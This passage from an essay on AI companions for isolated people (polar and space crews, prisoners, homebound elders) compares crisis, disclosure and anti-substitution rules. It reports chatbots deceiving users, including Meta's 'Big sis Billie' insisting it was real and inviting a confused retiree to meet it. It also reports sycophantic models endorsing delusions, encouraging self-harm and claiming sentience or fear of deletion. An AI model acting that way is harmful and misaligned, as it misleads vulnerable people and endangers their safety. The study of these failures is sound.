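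The technician at Concordia might still be talking to a companion at two in the morning in July, when the Sun hasn't risen for weeks. China's reminder to watch the time could help, since people easily lose track of the hour without daylight and many already sleep badly. The draft's prompt to stop would have been less useful, because everyone else is asleep and it is far too cold for a walk. The technician would learn from New York's notice only that the companion isn't human.

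However, the reminder is a poor safeguard against people substituting an AI companion for human company. A technician who talked to the companion from 7:00 to 8:50 every evening would miss dinner with the crew and spend almost 13 hours a week on it, but would never see the reminder because each session lasted less than two hours. The reminder would appear for a colleague who hardly used the companion but talked to it for three hours on the night her father died.

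In other settings, too, the length of a session doesn't show what the person gave up for it. Conversations with ElliQ, CareCall and Nova are normally far too short to trigger a two-hour reminder, but Martha Lipham skipped bingo for ElliQ, and a man in South Korea put off errands to wait for CareCall.

Sofi (2026), in *What China's Emotional AI Rules Get Right About Chatbot Design*, defends timed interruptions because they disrupt products built to hold people's attention, and because a timer can work without analysing anyone's messages. This privacy matters at a station where the employer may hold the records. A timer is worth having for these reasons, as long as nobody takes a lack of interruptions as evidence that the user is well.

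### An emergency contact for a prisoner

If a rule like China's applied to Nova, a prisoner would have to name somebody for the company to contact in a crisis. If he named his sister and the company told her at three in the morning that he wanted to die, she couldn't visit him or ring his cell. She could ring the prison, but staff might not answer.

The officers outside his door could reach him within a minute. But they work for the prison that isolates him, and he may expect them to search his cell or take away his belongings. If he knows that Nova will alert them, he may not tell it how he feels. An emergency contact works best when the person is both trusted and nearby, and a prisoner in solitary may have nobody like that. His sister could still be worth contacting because she can press the prison to act, but he would still need a fast response from someone inside the building.

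The American alternative, referral to a hotline, has a similar weakness because an isolation unit may restrict calls.

The rule can work for the other groups if they name the right person. At Concordia that would be the doctor, since a mother in Lyon could do little to help. A Mars crew would need to name someone inside the habitat. Homebound people are closest to the case the rule seems written for. For example, when Elicati fell, ElliQ rang a neighbour and then her daughter. However, the most isolated people may have no one to name, and it is unclear from the Chinese text whether they can still register.

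### Should a human take over in a crisis?

China's draft would have required a human operator to take over as soon as a user spoke explicitly of suicide or self-harm. Singer and Sheehan report the scholar Jeremy Daum's criticism that a stranger's sudden appearance in a conversation the user thought was private could make things worse. The user might feel watched, end the conversation and never confide in the assistant again.

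Sofi argues that companies offering emotional AI to millions of people should employ staff to handle crises. Software that looks for certain phrases can miss a person who words things differently. Crisis work also often means telling a person firmly not to do something, which is hard for an AI companion that has spent weeks agreeing with them. Sofi admits that false alarms could do harm too.

The staffing looks feasible. Sofi cites an estimate of 70.3 million active users of social AI apps in China. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If the same share applied to the Chinese apps and all their users were active weekly, about 105,000 people a week would need attention. At half an hour each, the work would take about 1,300 full-time staff, before counting false alarms. The rate among companion users could well be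 higher, and finding enough people with the right training might be harder than paying them.

Much of Daum's objection is about the surprise of a takeover. A service could tell people at sign-up that a human operator may join in an emergency, and the assistant could announce the operator beforehand. That would make a takeover less of a shock, but it wouldn't make an isolated user trust the operator. A prisoner can't tell whether an unseen operator is passing his words to the guards, and the technician may suspect that the operator works for the institute. A Mars crew would also wait up to 45 minutes for an operator's reply. Homebound people have the most to gain from a takeover, because an operator can send someone to their door.

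For these reasons, China's decision to drop compulsory human takeover seems right for isolated users, but leaving everything to software would be wrong. A provider could offer to connect the user with a person, and act without consent only when someone's life appears to be in immediate danger.

### Advice to see friends for someone who cannot leave home

Suggesting coffee with a friend is good advice for many people who have been talking to a chatbot all weekend. For a woman who hasn't been able to use the stairs since March, the same suggestion is a reminder of what she has lost, and she may also conclude that the assistant hasn't been listening.

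The aim behind the advice still makes sense. She could ring the friend or invite her round. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models can suggest this under the companies' standards, which call for the model to care about a person's other relationships but don't prescribe the wording. A fixed message that appears after a set number of minutes can't adapt to her situation. But the model has to know that she can't go out, so an assistant without memory may repeat the mistake every day.

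Advice to "see your friends" may send a crew member back to the people they have just quarrelled with, and a prisoner in an isolation cell can't follow it unless the prison allows a visit or a call.

Such advice also doesn't help if a council cancels the widow's weekly visitor because she now has an AI companion. China's ban on aiming to replace social interaction applies to the company that provides the companion, and the duties that New York and California impose apply to its operator, so none of these rules bind the council. The Mandela Rules limit what a prison may do to a prisoner, but no companion law requires an institution to keep up its visits after someone gets a companion.

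## How an assistant should behave in each kind of isolation

A test for unhealthy substitution has to cover what the provider does as well as what the user does, because a council can cancel a widow's visitor however well her assistant behaves. No researcher seems to have validated such a test, but the cases from Antarctica, orbit, prisons and people's homes suggest five questions:

1. What human contact was within the person's reach?
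2. Has that contact fallen since the person began using the assistant?
3. If so, did the user cause the fall, or did the provider?
4. Can the user stop without growing distress?
5. Does the person's daily functioning hold?

Contact within reach includes contact that the provider could allow or supply but doesn't. Otherwise, a prison that kept a man from all human contact could truthfully report that his chatbot hadn't replaced any. At a polar station in July, when nobody can visit, contact within reach means crewmates and people the user can call.

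Someone should count visits, calls, messages and shared meals before the person starts using the assistant, because few people remember them accurately six months later. If contact has fallen, whoever applies the test should ask why each visit or call stopped, since the reason may be unrelated to the assistant. A sister may be ill, for example, or a card partner may have changed shifts.

When someone loses access to an assistant, distress that keeps growing may be a sign of dependence, but missing it for a day or two is not. *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk* (Treuer and Incze, 2026), a viewpoint article rather than a trial, proposes treating intensive chatbot use as a possible behavioural addiction. A network failure can show how someone copes without the assistant, but taking it away from a prisoner just to find out would be cruel.

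Daily functioning means sleeping, eating, washing, taking medicine and doing any work the person has. *An Echo Chamber of One* (Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues, 2026) describes reported cases of people who developed delusions during heavy chatbot use, and whose use grew at the expense of sleep, self-care, work and relationships.

The assistant is a supplement if the user has as much human contact as before, is functioning, and can stop using it. If the provider has reduced contact that the user wanted, the substitution is unhealthy even if the user seems content. If the user has reduced it, the substitution is unhealthy when they can't stop using the assistant or are coping worse. Otherwise, it may simply be a choice. A user who can't stop, or who no longer sleeps, needs help even if they see as many people as before.

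### Four invented users

The following people are fictional, and their numbers are illustrative. The first is an 84-year-old widow who can't leave home. Before she got an assistant, she had 210 minutes of human contact a week. She now talks to the assistant for 160 minutes a week, about as much as the average active ElliQ user in New York. The table gives two versions of what happened next.

| Minutes per week | Before | Version A | Version B |
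|---|---|---|---|
| Calls with her sister | 100 | 90 | 40 |
| Volunteer visitor | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Neighbour | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| All human contact | 210 | 200 | 90 |
| Assistant | 0 | 160 | 160 |
| Human contact plus assistant | 210 | 360 | 250 |

In version A, her human contact has fallen by about 5%, which could amount to one short phone call. If she is sleeping and eating as usual and can do without the assistant, she is using it as a supplement. In version B, her human contact has fallen by 57%. The company's records would look the same in both versions, because she uses the assistant for 160 minutes in each. A researcher who counted all her conversations together would conclude that she had more company in version B than before.

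The widow lost 120 minutes in version B for two reasons. The council cancelled the volunteer when the assistant arrived, which took away 60 minutes. This is substitution by the provider. The widow also cut her weekly calls to her sister from five to two, which took away the other 60. Only the council can bring back the volunteer. The assistant can mention the sister, but the widow may have a good reason for calling her less.

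In May, a technician at Concordia ate with the crew every evening and played cards with them four nights a week. By July he still came to dinner but played only one night a week and talked to an assistant on the other three. He had chosen to see less of the crew, but he worked and slept normally. When the satellite link failed for four days, he was irritable on the first evening and read a novel on the rest. This doesn't look unhealthy, and seeing less of the others may even help in a crew where closer contact goes with more conflict. Taking dinner to his bunk and sleeping through his morning instrument checks would be unhealthy, even if he spent no more time with the assistant.

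A flight engineer on Mars records a message to her husband every day. During a two-week blackout, when the Sun blocks all signals, she records none and talks to an on-board AI companion each night. Neither she nor the space agency is to blame for the lost contact. But three weeks after the signal returns, she has sent him only two messages. She has also stopped sitting with her crewmates after dinner, and when the companion's computer breaks down, she sleeps worse until someone repairs it. By then she is substituting the companion for people, and this is harming her.

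The prisoner, a man in an isolation cell, saw a chaplain for half an hour a week and spoke to his sister for 15 minutes a month, which gave him about 135 minutes of contact a month. After giving him a chatbot, the prison moved the chaplain to other work for three weeks out of four, which cut the prisoner's contact to 45 minutes. He likes the chatbot and sleeps better, but this is still unhealthy substitution by the provider. The prison should restore the chaplain's weekly visits and let the prisoner keep the chatbot. If he became distressed without the chatbot, that would be weak evidence of dependence, since he would have almost nothing else. Even the original 135 minutes were far less than the prison could have allowed.

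### A chatbot that claimed to be real

In March 2025 Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old retired cook in New Jersey, set out to meet a young woman who was in fact a chatbot, and died after a fall on the way. Horwitz (2025) reported the story for Reuters in *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York*, using family interviews and the chat transcript. A stroke in 2017 had ended Wongbandue's career. Apart from his wife and children, his main social outlet was Facebook, where he stayed up late messaging friends in Thailand. By early 2025 he had bouts of confusion and had got lost in his own neighbourhood. His wife had booked a dementia screening, but the first appointment was three months away.

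The chatbot, "Big sis Billie", was a persona Meta created and offered through Facebook Messenger. It flirted with him, proposed a meeting and gave him an address in New York with a door code. He asked repeatedly whether it was real, and it answered, "I'm REAL and I'm sitting here blushing because of YOU!" His wife and daughter tried to talk him out of the trip, and his son called the police, who said they couldn't stop him. He fell in the dark while hurrying to a train with his suitcase, and died three days later.

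Meta had disclosed, though not prominently, that Billie was a machine. A line at the top of the chat said that AI generated the messages, but Billie's first few texts pushed it off the screen. The letters "AI" appeared in small type under the name, near a blue tick that Meta uses to mark authentic profiles. Meta's internal rules did not prohibit chatbots from telling users they were real or from suggesting meetings. A notice at the start of a conversation, like the one New York now requires, might have scrolled out of sight in the same way.

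His daughter Julie didn't mind that Billie told him what he wanted to hear, but asked, "why did it have to lie?" She thinks an honest answer would probably have deterred him. Nobody can be sure, because he was confused and had already dismissed his family's doubts. But he asked Billie the question several times, so he evidently had his own doubts, and a truthful reply might have settled them.

The five questions would not have identified this case. Wongbandue lived with his wife, nothing suggests that he saw less of his family because of Billie, and the whole transcript is about a thousand words long. An assistant therefore has to be honest from the first message, however little someone uses it. It should tell the truth every time a person asks whether it is real. If someone offers to visit it or buys it a present, it should explain that it is an AI without waiting to be asked. It should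 never claim to have a body or an address, or invite anyone to meet it. People with memory problems may need to be told many times that it is not a real person.

Such honesty may not make a companion much less appealing. Asia Research News' *Chatbot companions win over older adults by being genuine rather than ‘human’* describes a study in which 140 people in Singapore, aged 60 to 89, talked with Ami Chat, a voice chatbot with a cartoon avatar, and then answered questions about whether they would use such a chatbot in daily life. They were more willing to use one if they felt confident using Ami Chat, found it genuine and felt close to it in conversation. But among people who felt equally close to it, those who found it more humanlike were less willing. Yow Wei Quin, who led the study, concludes that people may like a chatbot that is good at conversation but dislike one that poses as a person,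 according to Asian Scientist's *Older Adults Prefer AI Companions That Don’t Pretend To Be Human* (2026).

Practical factors, such as ease of use and health, explained 26% of the variation in people's intentions. Closeness, genuineness and human-likeness explained another 27%. However, everyone used the same chatbot, so the study didn't compare a more humanlike version with a less humanlike one. People who feel close to a chatbot probably also tend to find it humanlike, which makes the two hard to separate statistically. *Older Adults’ Attitude Towards and Intent to Use of AI-Powered Conversational Agents* (Sou, Lau and colleagues, 2025), from the same laboratory, reports a similar pattern among 32 people. Its coefficients were 1.30 for the quality of the interaction and −0.65 for human-likeness. If these are standardised, a value above 1 suggests that the measures overlapped heavily.

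Both studies recorded first impressions. After talking to a companion every evening for a year, someone might want it to seem either more human or less human than they did at first. In the larger study, people who rated their health less positively were keener on the chatbot, mainly those who had trouble concentrating or were less satisfied with life. Some of these keen users may be especially easy to mislead, because people who have trouble concentrating may overlook a small label.

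### When nobody is there to disagree

Assistants can also mislead people by agreeing with false beliefs. Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for the tendency to agree and flatter. Developers train models partly on people's ratings of their replies, and people tend to give higher ratings to replies that match their opinions.

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, used a mathematical model to test whether a chatbot's agreement could lead even a perfectly rational person to false beliefs. The simulated user starts out thinking a claim is equally likely to be true or false. In each round, she says which way she leans. The chatbot then looks at two relevant facts, each with a 60% chance of pointing to the truth, and reports one. An impartial chatbot picks at random, while a sycophantic one picks or invents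 a fact that supports what she just said. She treats the report as honest evidence and revises her belief.

Each report that supports the false answer multiplies the odds she gives it by 0.6 ÷ 0.4, or 1.5. Once she has heard 12 more reports for it than against it, the odds are 1.5¹², or about 130 to 1, and she is more than 99% sure of it. This happened in half of the simulated 100-round conversations with a chatbot that was always sycophantic, but hardly ever with an impartial one. Stopping the chatbot from inventing facts made such errors rarer, as did warning the user that it might be sycophantic, but neither measure prevented them entirely.

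The simulated user has nobody else to talk to, and the same may be true of a man alone in a cell. If she also had a sister whom she trusted just as much, and who told her six facts pointing to the truth, her confidence in the false belief would drop to about 92%. Twelve such facts would bring it back to 50%. The sister would help even more by speaking up early, because a sycophantic chatbot supports whatever the user is already leaning towards.

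Real people are not ideal reasoners, but *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) reports a theory and an experiment in which conversations with sycophantic AI produced beliefs far removed from reality. For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), Moore, Anthis and colleagues studied 391,562 messages in the chat logs of 19 people who said, or whose relatives said, that chatbots had harmed them. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic. In *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026), an analysis of similar logs, chatbots endorsed delusions in 28.6% of their messages and users in 15.3% of theirs. A statistical model in which users and chatbots influenced each other fitted the logs better than one in which only users influenced chatbots.

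These people were not typical users, and severe cases seem to be uncommon. *“AI psychosis” appears rare but real* (Dolan, 2026) reports that 61% of the cases at one large medical centre were patients in their first episode of psychosis. A chatbot may also worsen an illness it did not cause. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties with drug-induced mania whose chatbot appeared to support his delusions and contradict medical advice. *Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) cautions that, without systematic research, nobody knows what illness most of the people in the reported cases have.

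*The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) lists social isolation among the conditions that contribute to such a loop, along with existing vulnerabilities and agreeable chatbots. This is plausible but largely theoretical. Moore and colleagues' logs have no comparison group, so they can't show how much isolation contributes. Being around other people isn't reliable protection either, since Wongbandue's family disagreed with him all day. Chatbots can also cause isolation. Chandra and colleagues describe Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, who came to believe he was trapped in a false universe. On a chatbot's advice, he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family.

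Some newer models do better, but not all. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) replayed parts of harmful conversations to various models and scored their next replies. GPT-4o showed delusional behaviour, such as endorsing a false belief or claiming to be sentient, in about 50% of replies. The later GPT-5.4 did so in 15.6%, and one version of Grok 4.20 in about 70%.

When *DelusionEval* added 350 earlier messages to the conversation, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm in a user with suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. Isolated people are likely to build up long histories with an assistant. Developers could give the model short notes about the user instead of the full transcript, though the paper doesn't show whether that would help.

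An assistant for isolated people should offer evidence against a doubtful belief before the user asks for it. Replika seems poorly suited to this. In *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*, Juneja and Lomidze (2026) used software to simulate nine vulnerable users and collected 1,674 of Replika's replies. Curiosity and caring were the most common emotions in the replies, disapproval was almost absent, and 15.2% of the replies were harmful. The simulated conversations were designed to be risky, so the rate of harmful replies is probably lower in everyday use.

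### Conduct by setting

The same principles require different things of an assistant in each setting.

| Setting | Contact to suggest | Who may be able to read the conversations | Who should take over in a crisis | Endings to prepare for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polar winter crew | A trusted crewmate; a call home | The institute | The station doctor | The first flight out |
| Space crew | A crewmate; a recorded message | The space agency | A crewmate with medical training | Landing |
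| Solitary confinement | A chaplain; a relative; a lawyer | The prison and its contractor | Staff who can reach the cell, with someone outside informed | Release; a new tablet supplier |
| Homebound older people | A relative; a neighbour; a volunteer caller | The company; sometimes family or a care agency | Emergency services; someone with a key | Closure of the service; a move to a care home |

The provider has to give the assistant an up-to-date list of the human contact available to the user. A prisoner can do little with "reach out to someone you trust," but may find it useful to hear that the chaplain comes on Thursday. The assistant should make one specific suggestion at a suitable moment and drop it if the user isn't interested.

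On the ninth day of the blackout, the flight engineer might tell her assistant that she has stopped recording messages because nothing gets through. It could reply, "You could still record them, and they'd all go out together next week." If she says she is too tired and would rather just talk, it could answer, "All right. Tell me about today, and I'll save any part you'd like him to hear." That gives her company that evening and makes her next message easier to record. When she says goodnight, it should say goodnight without asking another question.

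To let people leave easily, an assistant also has to avoid inventing feelings for itself. In Moore and colleagues' logs, after a chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient, the rest of the conversation was on average more than 50% longer than after other messages. Longer conversations may also have led to such claims. Either way, an assistant should not tell a lonely person that it will miss them or that it is afraid of being deleted. Many of the 19 users in the logs worried about their chatbots being erased.

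Before people confide in an assistant, they need to know who can read what they say. In *Concerns of Mental Health Amongst the Stars*, Bowers points out that astronauts may fear that admitting to distress will keep them off a later mission, and calls for limits on who can see and use such data. The assistant should explain plainly who has access at the start, and again when someone is about to reveal something sensitive. It should not promise privacy that the provider can't guarantee.

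A prisoner might write that an officer is reading his letters and ask whether he can give the officer's name. The assistant could reply, "The prison may be able to read this, so you can leave the name out if that worries you. What have you seen yourself?" If he says two letters arrived open, it could answer, "That could be routine, or you could be right. I can't check, but your lawyer can ask."

In a crisis, the user needs a person who can reach them or send someone. Moore and colleagues found 69 messages in which users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. Chatbots discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in only 56.4% of these cases, and they encouraged or assisted self-harm in 9.9%. Long conversation histories seem to weaken safeguards, so a developer could have a second model check only the last few messages for danger. That model would sometimes mistake a joke for a crisis,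 so when it flags a message, the assistant should ask the user about it directly before the system alerts anyone, unless the danger is immediate.

The assistant and the company that runs it should start preparing users weeks before the isolation or the service ends. The assistant can help the technician plan whom to see in his first week home, and help a prisoner copy telephone numbers and appointments onto paper to take with him. A company closing its service should give users notice and a copy of anything they want to keep. It should also arrange for a person to ring homebound users after the last day, because the assistant won't be there to notice if someone takes the loss badly.

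### An adult who prefers the machine

Some people will object that all this is patronising, because an adult may prefer an assistant's company to her sister's, just as some people prefer novels to dinner parties, and shouldn't have to justify it. Brenda Lam, a 69-year-old retired banker in Singapore, uses a later version of Ami Chat at least once a week for ideas on how to enjoy life. "It motivates me," she told Mikhail (2025) of Fortune. She hardly needs an assistant to question her about her relationships. *Navigating Privacy and Trust* (2025) argues that older people should be active decision makers in how such assistants work.

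The objection is right about many users. If the widow in version B knows that the assistant is a machine, knows who can read her conversations, could ring her sister tomorrow and is managing well, the three missing calls are her own business. The assistant might mention them once, but if it kept reminding her, it would be treating her preference as a sign that something is wrong.

Her preference doesn't settle what the council owes her, though, because losing the volunteer wasn't her choice, even if ringing her sister less was. Even if she told the council she was happy with the assistant, the council should ask her directly whether she still wants the visits, and let her change her mind later. Likewise, the prisoner can't show that he prefers the chatbot to people unless the prison gives him the chance to talk to people.

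A person's preference also carries less weight if they have tried and failed to use the assistant less, or are too confused to understand what it is. For example, Wongbandue wanted to go to New York to meet a woman who didn't exist.

Members of a small crew have duties to one another. The technician has to turn up for fire drills and notice if a colleague is ill, but he may spend his free evenings as he likes, even if his crewmates want him to play cards.
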